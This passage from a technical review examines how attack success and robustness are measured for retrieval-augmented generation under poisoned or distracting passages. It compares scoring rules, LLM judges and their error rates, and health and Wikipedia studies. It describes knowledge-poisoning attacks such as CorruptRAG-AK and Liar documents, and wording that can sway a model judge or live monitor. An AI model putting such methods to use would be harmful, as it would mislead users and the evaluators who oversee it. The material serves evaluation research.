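The human readers in these two studies used slightly different criteria. Zou and colleagues rejected the "alternate universe" answer because it didn't give the target as the real answer. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the output was consistent with the target answer, and they told their judge to decide only whether the response contained that answer, regardless of which answer was correct. If the target is Sydney, a judge that follows this instruction should count "Some passages say Sydney, but the capital is Canberra" as a match. The judge's close agreement with the human count therefore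 shows that it can detect paraphrases of the target answer, but doesn't show that it can tell whether a response endorses that answer.

### What counts as a success

Later papers changed the rule for counting an attack as successful. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) requires the response to contain the target answer but not the correct one. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports three success rates for the same attack. The first is based on string matching, the second on GPT-4's judgment of whether the output endorses the target answer, and the third requires that endorsement to persist when the user rephrases the question three times. Tests of the retriever alone generate no answer, and sometimes count an attack as successful if the poisoned passage ranks above the correct one.

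| Rule for counting a success | Where it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The target answer is present | Zou and colleagues and Qian, by string; Zhang and colleagues, by judge | Counts answers that name the target to reject it |
| The target is present and the correct answer is absent | Korn | If applied by string, misses answers that name the correct answer to reject it |
| A judge finds that the answer endorses the target | Lu and colleagues; Qian | Depends on the judge's accuracy |
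| The endorsement persists over rephrased questions | Qian | Leaves out attacks that work only on the original wording |
| The poisoned passage ranks above the correct one | Tests of retrieval | Ignores what the model does with the passage |

The next table applies the first three rules to ten invented answers to the question about Australia's capital. The first two rules match literal strings, and the third follows a careful reader's judgment. The labels in the second column come from Korn.

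| Answer under attack | Kind of answer | "Sydney" present | "Sydney" present, "Canberra" absent | Endorses Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | confident correct | no | no | no |
| Canberra; one passage wrongly says Sydney | correct with detection | yes | no | no |
| Probably Canberra, but I can't be sure | uncertain correct | no | no | no |
| Some passages say Canberra, others Sydney | hedging | yes | no | no |
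| I don't know | unknown | no | no | no |
| One passage says Sydney, but I can't confirm it | unknown | yes | yes | no |
| Probably Sydney, but I can't be sure | uncertain incorrect | yes | yes | yes |
| Sydney | confident incorrect | yes | yes | yes |
| It is Sydney, not Canberra | confident incorrect | yes | no | yes |
| The capital is the country's largest city | confident incorrect | no | no | yes |
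| **Attack success rate** | | **60%** | **30%** | **40%** |

Although the 30% and 40% rates are close, only two answers count as successes under both rules, "Sydney" and "Probably Sydney, but I can't be sure". The persistent rate is 20% if the system repeats its endorsement after every rephrasing for only "Sydney" and "It is Sydney, not Canberra". The retrieval rule gives 100% if the poisoned passage ranked first every time. The same ten answers can produce any of five success rates, depending on the rule.

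Korn avoids one of these errors by having a language model judge meaning instead of searching for strings, so "It is Sydney, not Canberra" should count as a successful attack. An answer that mentions the target but declines to confirm it and gives no alternative is still hard to score under this rule, because it contains the target and omits the correct answer even though the attack hasn't misled the system.

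Published figures rarely isolate the effect of the scoring rule. Qian notes that PoisonedRAG reported 97%, compared with 48.2% in the *SilentRetrieval* experiments, which used judged endorsement. But those experiments also used one poisoned passage instead of five, a smaller corpus, other target answers and a different language model, so it is impossible to tell from the two figures how much of the drop comes from the scoring rule.

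The choice of questions matters as well. Korn reports the rate over all questions, over those for which the retriever returned the poisoned passage, over those that the system answered correctly before the attack, and over those that meet both conditions. Let $S_i$ be 1 if the attack on question $i$ succeeds, $C_i$ be 1 if the system was right before it, and $R_i$ be 1 if the poisoned passage was retrieved. The strictest of these rates is

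$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{both}}=\frac{\sum_i S_i\,C_i\,R_i}{\sum_i C_i\,R_i}.$$

When the attack was a plainly written false passage with no text added to help retrieval, the attack success rate (ASR) against an ordinary RAG system was 32.8% over all questions and 49.3% under this formula. The rates differ because the passage reached the prompt only about 61.5% of the time. The first rate measures the risk the passage poses to the whole system, while the second measures how well the language model resists the passage once it is in the prompt. A defense that filters passages should lower the first rate but could leave the second unchanged.

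### Seven kinds of answer in four RAG designs

Korn used these rates and labels to compare four RAG designs, all built on GPT-5-mini. The test used 921 NQ questions, with one poisoned passage per question, under three conditions: a clean corpus, the plainly written false passage, and CorruptRAG-AK. Korn excluded questions for which the retriever found no correct evidence in the clean corpus. The four designs produced 11,052 answers in total.

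The vanilla design puts the top ten passages into one prompt. The agentic design lets the model search any number of times and reword its searches. MADAM-RAG gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, lets the copies debate, and then combines their responses into one answer. The recursive language model (RLM) receives every passage from every article with a passage in the top 100 search results, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to inspect and compare them.

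GPT-5-mini again served as the judge, sorting each answer into one of the seven kinds in the table of ten answers. "Correct with detection" means the system gives the right answer and flags the contradiction, and "hedging" means it presents both answers without committing to either. Korn treats "correct with detection" as the safest outcome, followed by a plain correct answer, hedging, no definite answer, and a wrong answer. Hedging ranks above no definite answer because the user sees the right answer and knows to check. Korn acknowledges that these two could reasonably be swapped where users might act on any option they are shown.

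| Design | Correct, clean corpus | CorruptRAG-AK: ASR, all questions | CorruptRAG-AK: ASR, questions right before attack | Plain false passage: ASR, right before attack and passage retrieved | CorruptRAG-AK: judged correct with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 92.0% | 83.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% | 7.5% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 45.9% | 43.8% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 51.9% | 45.5% | 44.7% | 21.6% |
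| RLM | 91.5% | 27.0% | 24.4% | 16.1% | 12.7% |

Three of the designs are almost equally accurate on a clean corpus, but CorruptRAG-AK's success rate against them ranges from 24.4% to 81.9% on questions they could answer before the attack. Reports of an attack success rate for GPT-5-mini should therefore describe the system around the model. The RLM's low rate has at least two possible causes, which the experiment can't separate. Its code may compare evidence better, or the one poisoned passage may carry less weight among thousands of unpoisoned ones.

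Korn's rule excludes replies that give the correct answer, yet the vanilla rate is still 83.0%. Counting mere mentions is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Zhurekbay and colleagues and *Needle-in-RAG* report conflicting results for GPT-5-mini. Differences in prompts and attacks seem more likely.

The agentic design and MADAM-RAG have similar success rates on questions they could answer before the attack, but users would experience them very differently. Without an attack, MADAM-RAG hedged on 29.6% of questions and gave no definite answer on 11.7%. CorruptRAG-AK turned many of these non-answers into wrong answers. From the figures in the table, the attack succeeded on about 60% of the questions that MADAM-RAG had not answered correctly before the attack. Korn cautions that the version tested was a reimplementation with a different model and some changes to the debate, so the original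 MADAM-RAG may do better.

Both attacks promote the same wrong answer, so comparing them shows the effect of CorruptRAG-AK's wording once the passage is in the prompt. The difference is 33 points for the vanilla design, 29 for the agentic design, 8 for the RLM and less than one for MADAM-RAG. Each copy of the model in MADAM-RAG sees only one passage and has no competing passage to reject, which may be why the claim that other sources are out of date adds so little. The comparison is approximate because the retriever missed the plain passage for many questions, and those questions are missing from one side.

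MADAM-RAG also has the highest rate of judged contradiction detection, but Korn's check against human labels suggests that the judge overstates these rates. People agreed with its "correct with detection" label only about 48.5% of the time. The judge found practically all the real cases but added roughly as many false ones. If it makes this mistake equally often for every design, halving the rates corrects them to about 11% for MADAM-RAG and 4% for the vanilla design. The error rate may differ for MADAM-RAG, however, because it hedges so much. The success rates are more reliable, since the judge did far better on confident wrong answers, with an F1 of 93.2%.

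### A language model as the judge

Lu and colleagues report the best-documented human check of a judge on attacked answers. Three researchers independently labeled 300 examples, 100 from each of three collections, and the majority vote set the final label. Like the judge, they saw the target answer and the answers from before and after poisoning. The judge was instructed to decide whether the answer presents the central false claim as true, and to count the attack as failed if the answer is a refusal or mentions the claim only to debunk it.

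| Collection | Both say success | Only the judge says success | Only people say success | Both say failure | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 70 | 1 | 3 | 26 | 96% | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | 73 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 93% | 0.81 |
| MS-MARCO | 52 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 96% | 0.92 |
| All three | 195 | 8 | 7 | 90 | 95% | 0.89 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from the two sets of labels if they were unrelated, then

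$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Most attacks on HotpotQA succeed, so chance alone would give 64% agreement, and the observed 93% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.81. Overall, the judge counted 203 successful attacks and the human readers counted 202, because the judge's false positives and false negatives were nearly equal in number.

They would not cancel in a test of a strong defense. The judge called 8 of the 98 failed attacks successes, an error rate $a$ of 8.2%, and missed 7 of the 202 successful ones, an error rate $b$ of 3.5%. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge should on average report

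$$m=p(1-b)+(1-p)a.$$

If the true attack success rate were 5%, the rate measured by the judge would be about 13%. Even a perfect defense would appear to let 8% of attacks through. An evaluator who has human labels can correct for this by computing $p = (m-a)/(1-a-b)$, but the estimate of $a$ comes from only 98 failed attacks, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Failed attacks on a defended system may also produce more answers that discuss the false claim and reject it, which are harder to grade than plain refusals. Labels collected on undefended systems are therefore a weak basis for comparing two defenses with low measured rates.

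The studies checked their judges in different ways:

| Study | Judge | What the judge decides | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | whether the answer contains the target | human reading, six attacks | ASR within 4 points |
| Lu and colleagues | deepseek-chat | whether the answer adopts the target as true | 300 majority labels | 95% agreement, kappa 0.81–0.92 |
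| Korn | GPT-5-mini | which of seven kinds the answer is | 384 human labels | 86.5% agreement, kappa 0.80 |
| Qian | GPT-4 | whether the answer endorses the target | Claude 3 Opus | kappa 0.81 |

Korn's agreement is lower partly because choosing among seven labels is harder than choosing between two. The 384 answers also come from at most 41 questions, each repeated across the twelve combinations of design and condition, so they are less varied than answers to 384 separate questions would be. Qian reports agreement between two language models and found that the success rate barely changed when GPT-4 graded the same 500 questions three times. Both results show that the grading is consistent, but two models could still misread an answer in the same way, and one model can repeat the same mistake.

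#### Mistakes that the judge and the annotators share

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot rule out errors shared by the judge and the annotators. Wrong labels in the test set are an obvious source of such errors. In most of these studies, a language model writes the "incorrect" target answer, which is sometimes correct. Korn used GPT-5-mini with web search to look for such cases, and it classed the target as fully valid for 229 questions, roughly a fifth of those it checked. Korn removed these questions but kept another 110 in which the target was partly right. No person reviewed the classifications, and human labelers later marked 24 more responses in the validation sample as unusable for similar reasons, so the filter probably missed some cases.

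If the target answer is true, a system that gives it has answered correctly, but the evaluation still records a successful attack. Neither the judge nor the annotators in the *ToxicRAG* check received a reference answer that might have revealed the mistake, so they could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Zou and colleagues reduced this risk by checking every target answer by hand, which is practical for 100 questions per collection but less so for thousands.

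The judge often has another role in the experiment. Lu and colleagues used deepseek-chat both to write the poisoned passages and to grade the results. In their comparison with human readers, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the attack, the system and the judge. In Korn's tests, the same model answers the questions and judges the answers. This overlap matters less here because deciding whether a text endorses "Sydney" as the capital of Australia mostly takes careful reading. It would be a serious fault if the judge had to supply the capital itself, because it might make the same mistake as the system. Using a judge from another model family would still be a simple precaution.

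#### Answers that are neither a yes nor a no

Most judges must return yes or no, but some answers don't clearly fit either label. One output that Lu and colleagues list as a successful attack begins "According to the revised narrative" and then gives the false date. Some readers would think this endorses the date, while others would think it carefully attributes the date to a source. Their judge also returns a confidence between 0 and 1, but the success rate uses only the yes-or-no decision, so a borderline case counts as much as a clear one.

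Korn gives separate labels to answers that lean one way but express doubt, then merges them with confident answers for the main results. "Probably Sydney, but I can't be sure" is therefore counted with the confident wrong answers, which are described as the most dangerous because they give the user no reason to check. An answer that expresses doubt does give the user a reason to check. Merging the labels raises agreement with the human labels only slightly, from 86.5% to 88.0%, so most of the disagreement has other causes. An evaluator could instead report doubtful answers separately and give the success rate both with and without them. This would show readers whether the ranking of defenses depends on how doubtful answers are counted.

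#### Text that sways the judge

Some wording can affect a model judge's verdict regardless of what the answer says. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that models grading answers against a reference often accepted responses with no substance, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock phrase about reasoning carefully. Those judges were grading correctness, usually in reasoning tasks, so their error rates don't carry over to judges that decide whether an answer endorses a claim. The weakness is still relevant because an attacker who writes a retrieved passage also influences the wording of the answer the judge reads.

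In an ordinary experiment, researchers can mislead the automatic judge without intending to. If they revise an attack until its judged success rate stops rising, they may keep wording that changes the judge's verdict but not what a reader would believe. The same can happen when they tune a defense to lower that rate. The risk is greater for a judge that monitors a live system, because an attacker gains if it labels a poisoned answer harmless.

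The judges used by Korn and by Lu and colleagues receive the system's answers but not the retrieved passages. This limits how much of the attacker's text reaches them, but they still receive any that the system copies into its answer. Checking a judge against human labels from an earlier attack does little to guard against errors on a new one, which may produce wording that the judge has never been tested on. Evaluators need a new sample of human-labeled answers for each new kind of attack, and it should include enough failed attacks to estimate how often the judge mistakes a failure for a success.

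## Experiments that plant misleading text and measure the loss of accuracy

Researchers planted misleading text in question-answering tests years before anyone attacked RAG systems. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took a sample of SQuAD questions, added one misleading sentence to the paragraph supplied with each, and measured how far a model's F1 fell. Because SQuAD supplies the right paragraph, any loss comes from how the model reads it.

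Let $v$ be the F1 between the answer of a model $f$ and the reference answer $a$ to a question $q$ about a paragraph $p$. Standard accuracy is the average of $v$ over the test set $D$. An adversary $A$ is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model, and returns an altered example. *Adversarial accuracy* is the average over the altered examples:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big).$$

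This number is meaningful only if a person who reads the altered paragraph would still give the reference answer, so the added sentences must not contradict that answer. For example, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" resembles a question about the city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880 but concerns someone else. A poisoned passage would claim that Tesla moved to Chicago. The test therefore measures distraction by text that only looks relevant, which is a milder threat than false evidence.

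### Two ways to write the distracting sentence

Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, first alters the question automatically, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and names and numbers with similar ones to change its meaning. It then picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list and uses about 50 grammar rules to combine it with the altered question into a statement. Crowd workers repair the grammar, and other workers reject sentences that are ungrammatical or contradict the reference answer, leaving up to five sentences per question. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps whichever produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a sentence at random, so it needs no access to the model.

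The other method, AddAny, adds ten English words without regard to grammar, so the result is gibberish. It starts with random common words and repeatedly replaces one with whichever other common word or word from the question most lowers the model's expected F1. AddAny needs many more queries than AddSent and requires access to the model's probabilities for different answers.

The team tested 1,000 questions, with these average F1 scores:

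| Who answered | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen published models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Four models used to develop the attacks | 75.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | not tested |

The fall from 75.4 to 36.4 is the best-known result, but the scores for people help to interpret it. People lost 13.1 points under AddSent and only 3.4 under AddOneSent. Jia and Liang attribute most of the difference to ordinary mistakes. AddSent keeps the worst result, and if five groups answer the same question, one may well get it wrong. The same problem can affect a language model that samples its answers at random, because repeated attempts will produce some errors that the attack did not cause.

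Jia and Liang also found that when any of the four main models went from a right answer to a wrong one under AddSent, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases.

The BiDAF model scored 34.8 under AddSent, and 70.4 after retraining on examples with similar misleading sentences. The researchers then changed the list of fake answers and put the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. High accuracy against a known attack can therefore come from familiarity with that attack, which is a serious concern for RAG defenses tuned and tested on PoisonedRAG.

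### Random noise at five strengths

Jia and Liang's attacks have a single strength, whereas Saadat, Asad and Ishmam (2024) increased the noise in steps in *Contextual Breach*. They took the first 30,000 question-answer pairs in SQuAD and corrupted the paragraphs with seven kinds of noise: synonyms, deleted characters, inserted characters, swapped words, inserted words, typos and grammatical mistakes. Each kind had five levels. At level $L$, a sentence gets $L/5$ changes per word, so a ten-word sentence gets two changes at level 1 and ten at level 5.

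They call their basic score accuracy, but it is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's answer and the reference answer. They then summarize the scores at different levels with three formulas. If $P_0$ is the score on clean text and $P_i$ the score at level $i$, the *Robustness Index* is the average relative change:

$$\Upsilon=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{|P_0-P_i|}{P_0}.$$

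Lower values are better. The *Error Rate*, despite its name, is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores $y_i$ at noise levels $x_i$:

$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

A slope closer to zero means that the score falls more slowly. The *Noise Impact Factor* divides each score by the similarity between the clean context $c_0$ and the noisy context $c_i$, to give more credit for coping with heavier damage:

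$$\kappa=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{P_i}{\cos(c_0,c_i)}.$$

BERT, a language model from 2018, scored as follows when the noise deleted characters:

| Noise level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.765 | 0.683 | 0.623 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.535 |
| Drop from level 0 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.142 | 0.181 | 0.209 | 0.230 |

The five drops average 0.169, and dividing by 0.765 gives a Robustness Index of 0.221. The slope is −0.785/17.5, or −0.045. Both match the printed values, but the slope does so only if the fit includes the clean text as level 0. Fitting levels 1 to 5 alone would give −0.036, because that leaves out the first step, where the fall is steepest.

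The printed Noise Impact Factors don't match their formula. BERT's factor for deleted characters is 4.148, but its average score over the five levels is only 0.596, so a mean of 4.148 would require the noisy paragraphs to have a similarity of about 0.14 to the originals. The printed factor of 4.091 for grammatical mistakes would imply a similarity of only 0.17, even though such mistakes leave most of the text intact. If the figures are sums over the five levels rather than means, the implied similarities are about 0.72 and 0.85, which are much more believable. Omitting the division by five would not change how the models rank, but the values could not be compared with those from a study that applies the formula as written.

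This experiment measures accuracy by embedding similarity because the models copy their answers from damaged text. One model answered "Mc O 8" when the reference was "Mac OS 8", which a reader would understand but EM would give no credit. But an embedding model may also place "Sydney" fairly close to "Canberra", since both are Australian cities, so a wrong answer would get partial credit. This would understate the damage from a poisoning attack, where the target answer is usually a plausible alternative of the same type.

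The clean scores also raise doubts. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, scored 0.999 on clean text, compared with BERT's 0.765. Only about 10,000 of SQuAD's public questions are outside its training set, so most of the 30,000 probably come from the training set. A model already fine-tuned on SQuAD would have been trained on those questions, so a near-perfect clean score would partly reflect memorization.

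*Contextual Breach* describes its noise as adversarial, but its software makes random changes that aren't aimed at any particular answer. The results give some indication of how models handle typing or scanning errors, but they don't estimate the damage from an attacker who writes clean, fluent and false text.

### Counting the correct answers that survive

In a RAG test, an average score can stay the same while the system loses some correct answers and gains others. Park and Lee, in *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), where RALM means a retrieval-augmented language model, avoid this with a metric called *Robustness under Additional Document* (RAD). They first collect the questions that a system answers correctly from its top five documents. They then add one more document and count how many of these answers remain correct. If $C$ is the set of questions answered correctly before the addition and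 $C^{+}$ the set answered correctly after it,

$$\mathrm{RAD}=100\times\frac{|C\cap C^{+}|}{|C|}.$$

They also introduced an attack called GenADV, which applies the idea behind AddSent to RAG. A language model combines the question and its answer into a sentence, such as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen was awarded the first Nobel Prize in Physics." The model then swaps the names for similar ones to make a different statement, such as "Jesse Douglas was the first recipient of the Fields Medal," and expands this into a passage. Filters remove any passage that contains the correct answer. The passage goes into a random position among the five retrieved documents, all of which stay in the prompt.

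Gemma, a small open model from Google, had a RAD of 83.8 on NQ and 84.0 on PopQA, another collection of factual questions. It therefore lost about 16 of every 100 correct answers when one distracting passage was added, even though the passage made no false claim about the question. When Park and Lee instead added the document that the retriever had ranked sixth, five of seven models did worse on NQ than with a random document. Ordinary search results can evidently distract a model even when there is no attacker.

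The random document is also a useful control. In a related test, Park and Lee told the models that they could reply "unanswerable". For NQ questions whose answers appeared in the retrieved documents, GPT-4o-mini's RAD was 97.3 with a random document and 90.9 with a GenADV passage. The model lost about 9 in 100 correct answers under attack, but it also lost almost 3 in 100 when the extra document was unrelated to the question. Without this control, researchers would attribute the entire loss to the attack.

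#### From distraction to a false answer

A separate experiment in the same paper is closer to poisoning. Park and Lee replaced the correct answer with a similar name or value, had a language model write a passage in support of the false version, and placed it among the five retrieved documents. They again used only questions that the system had answered correctly, and sorted the new answers into three groups:

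| Model, NQ questions | Kept the correct answer | Gave the planted answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion parameters | 82.6% | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 75.9% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Gemma | 57.9% | 33.5% | 8.7% |

Gemma kept 84% of its correct answers when the added passage was merely distracting and 58% when it supported a false answer. The two figures may cover slightly different questions, because each method discards some, but the gap is large. A RAD score from GenADV therefore probably overestimates resistance to poisoning considerably. The three-way count also separates the attacker's successes from other losses, which RAD alone can't do.

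RAD covers only the questions that the system answered correctly at the start, so it leaves out answers that become correct after the misleading text is added. A system that answers only 10 of 100 questions correctly, and still gets those 10 right afterward, scores a perfect 100. Park and Lee also check answers by substring matching, which has its usual errors.

### Giving credit for admitting ignorance

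A system sometimes has no way to be right. Its documents lack the answer and the model doesn't know it either, so the best response is to say so. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, built a benchmark around this case. They first ask the model each question without any documents. Their rule for a robust response then depends on whether it knew the answer:

| Retrieved documents | Model knew the answer | Model did not know the answer |
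|---|---|---|
| Contain the answer | must answer correctly | must answer correctly |
| Do not contain the answer | must answer correctly | must indicate that the answer is unavailable |

Each response scores 1 if it follows the rule and 0 otherwise. The team altered the questions with typing errors, synonyms, changed grammar and irrelevant additions. They altered the documents by translating them into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps the answer, or by deleting the part that contains the answer. They also used the documents that three different retrievers returned. If $Q$ and $D$ are the sets of question and document versions, originals included, the overall score for a question is

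$$\frac{1}{|Q||D|}\sum_{q'\in Q}\sum_{d'\in D} r(q',d'),$$

where $r$ is the 0-or-1 score for the response. Separate scores vary only the question, only the document or only the retriever.

Nine models scored between 0.42 (GPT-4.1-mini) and 0.57 (Qwen3-14B) overall on 6,000 questions about finance, economics and public policy. GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 when only the question varied and 0.44 when only the document did. Altered documents were the weakest point for seven of the nine models, not for all of them as Zeng and colleagues conclude. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, scored lowest with the documents that real retrievers returned.

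RARE scores don't measure the loss of accuracy, because a financial question that a model can't answer even from the original document lowers its robustness score as much as one it gets wrong because the document was altered. Such failures are probably common, since the test includes multi-step questions. A low score could therefore mean that the alterations cause the model's errors, or only that the model can't answer many of the questions from the original documents.

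None of the deliberate alterations inserts a false answer. The rule could cover that case, because Zeng and colleagues state that a model that knows the answer should give it even if the retrieved documents are incorrect. Under the rule, a model that doesn't know the answer and receives only false documents should say that no answer is available. This is hard because the model would have to detect that a fluent passage is false without knowing the truth. The grading would also need to change, because accepting an answer when the strings match or the embeddings have a similarity above 0.9 doesn't reliably distinguish endorsing a claim from rejecting it.

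SafeRAG, a 2025 benchmark for RAG security, uses multiple-choice options to grade answers that mix true and false content. It computes one F1 score for the correct options and another for the incorrect ones. Suppose a question has two true options and two false ones, and a grader uses the system's answer to sort all four. If the answer supports both true options and one false option, the grader puts three options in the "correct" group, two of them rightly, so F1 for correct options is $2\cdot2/(3+2)=0.80$. The "incorrect" group holds one option, rightly, so F1 for incorrect options is $2\cdot1/(1+2)=0.67$. Now suppose a second answer leaves out a true fact but repeats nothing false. If the grader puts the missing fact in the "incorrect" group, the two values swap to 0.67 and 0.80. The average is 0.73 in both cases, although only the first answer repeats a falsehood, so the difference is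 visible only when the two scores are compared separately.

### High robustness without an attacker

A different study from 2025 gives a much more reassuring picture. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with passages from Wikipedia. They supplied between 5 and 100 passages, in the retriever's order, in reverse or shuffled. Let $f(q,k,o)$ be 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly from $k$ passages in order $o$, and let $f(q,0)$ be its score with no passages. Their *no-degradation rate* is

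$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\big],$$

where $Z$ is the number of combinations. It is the share of cases in which retrieval does no harm. *Retrieval size robustness* is the share of cases in which a larger number of passages does at least as well as every smaller number:

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{1}{Z'}\sum_{q,o}\sum_{i>1}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k_i,o)\ge f(q,k_j,o)\ \text{for all } j<i\big],$$

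where $k_1<k_2<\dots$ are the numbers of passages tried and $Z'$ again counts the cases. *Retrieval order robustness* measures how little the result changes with the order, using the standard deviation $\sigma$ over the orders:

$$\mathrm{ROR}=\frac{1}{Z''}\sum_{q,k}\big(1-2\,\sigma_o[f(q,k,o)]\big),$$

where $Z''$ is the number of pairs of $q$ and $k$.

All 11 models scored above 80% on all three metrics, and GPT-4o and o3-mini passed 90%. Cao and colleagues conclude that operators can use RAG without worrying too much about how many passages to supply or in what order. They state that their study does not cover deliberate corruption of the documents.

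Even within that scope, the metrics overrate weak models. NDR counts a question as "no degradation" if the model answers it wrongly both with and without passages, and a model that is always wrong scores 100% on all three metrics. This helps explain why larger models sometimes had a lower NDR, since they answer more questions correctly without passages and so have more correct answers to lose. On about 14% of all questions, Mistral Large was right without passages but wrong with them. If a model could answer half of the questions without passages, that 14% would be 28% of its correct answers, a loss that is easy to overlook when NDR is reported as 86%.

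### Hostile documents in a health test

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested six models with hostile documents. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labeled real web documents about each question as helpful or harmful, and language models had written more misleading documents using six methods. In the main test, the model received one question and one document. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether the response took the same position as the accepted medical answer. Its judgments agreed well with those of a second model used as a check (kappa of 0.90 for the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 for the others).

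The table gives the share of responses that took the right position when the question was worded neutrally.

| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web document | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web document | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
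| Helpful document with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| False document written from scratch ("Liar") | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

A language model writes each Liar document, like each PoisonedRAG passage, from the question and the wrong position. A single Liar document made GPT-4.1 answer general health questions incorrectly more than 95% of the time.

NDR allows a rough comparison between this result and Cao and colleagues'. GPT-4.1 was right 88.9% of the time with no document and 4.4% with a Liar document, so the document turned a right answer into a wrong one in at least 84.5% of cases. Its NDR was therefore at most about 16%, compared with more than 80% for every model on Wikipedia passages. For the harmful web documents, the same calculation gives an NDR of at most 49%. These bounds are approximate because questions with more documents count for more.

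People wrote those harmful web documents, probably without trying to fool a RAG system, yet the documents still cut GPT-4.1's accuracy by more than half. Cao and colleagues' results must therefore be reassuring partly because Wikipedia is a fairly reliable corpus, as well as because there was no attacker.

The health test is also harsh because the model sees only one document, with nothing to contradict it. Amirshahi and colleagues also tested mixtures of documents and report that including helpful evidence can preserve robustness. The single-document figures, like those from the main PoisonedRAG experiment, are a poor guide to what happens when one passage in ten is false.

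The COVID-19 results suggest that a model's accuracy without documents poorly predicts its resistance to harmful ones. GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on COVID-19 and general health questions when given no document, but with a harmful web document it answered 70.3% of the COVID-19 questions correctly and 37.7% of the general health questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models more heavily against COVID-19 misinformation. The training data may also contain more corrections of COVID-19 rumors than of folk remedies.

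The wording of the question also affected accuracy. With no document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of general health questions correctly when the user's phrasing leaned toward the truth and 66.7% when it leaned toward a false answer. A robustness test that uses only neutral questions would not detect this difference.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there are so few questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1 with no document runs from 74% to 100%. The intervals for the document conditions are much narrower (1.7% to 7.0% for Liar documents), but their width is consistent with treating all 229 documents as independent. Several documents share one question about zinc in pregnancy, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. It could hardly be large enough to explain a fall from 88.9% to 4.4%.

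### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

These studies compute robustness scores from raw answers in different ways, and the choice of method can change which of two systems looks better. The table gives an example for each choice. The systems in the third row are invented, and the others come from the results of Jia and Liang and of Saadat and colleagues.

| Choice | Systems compared | Result by one measure | Result by the other |
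|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute or relative drop | Logistic regression and ReasoNet, under AddSent | Loses 27.2 and 41.7 points: **logistic regression** looks better | Loses 54% and 51% of its score: **ReasoNet** looks better |
| Strength of the attack | BERT and RoBERTa, with inserted words | Loses 14.5% and 7.5% at level 1: **RoBERTa** looks better | Loses 34% and 41% at level 5: **BERT** looks better |
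| All questions or only those correct before | System A (90 right, then 63) and system B (60 right, then 54) | 63% and 54% right under attack: **A** looks better | Keeps 70% and 90% of its correct answers: **B** looks better |
| Average or worst case | DCR and the BiDAF ensemble, with added sentences | F1 of 45.1 and 46.9 with a random sentence: **BiDAF** looks better | F1 of 37.8 and 34.2 with the worst sentence: **DCR** looks better |

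#### Absolute or relative drop

Absolute drops favor systems that were weak to start with. The logistic regression model had an F1 of only 50.4 on clean text, so it had fewer points to lose than a model that started at 81.1. A relative drop corrects for this but hides the starting level. Saadat and colleagues' metrics disagree because the Robustness Index is relative and the slope is absolute. With deleted characters, BERT has a worse index than RoBERTa (0.221 and 0.206) but a better slope (−0.045 and −0.060). RoBERTa scores higher at every noise level, so a user choosing between the two would want RoBERTa here despite its worse slope. Readers can calculate either kind of drop if a paper reports the scores before and after the attack.

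#### One strength or a curve

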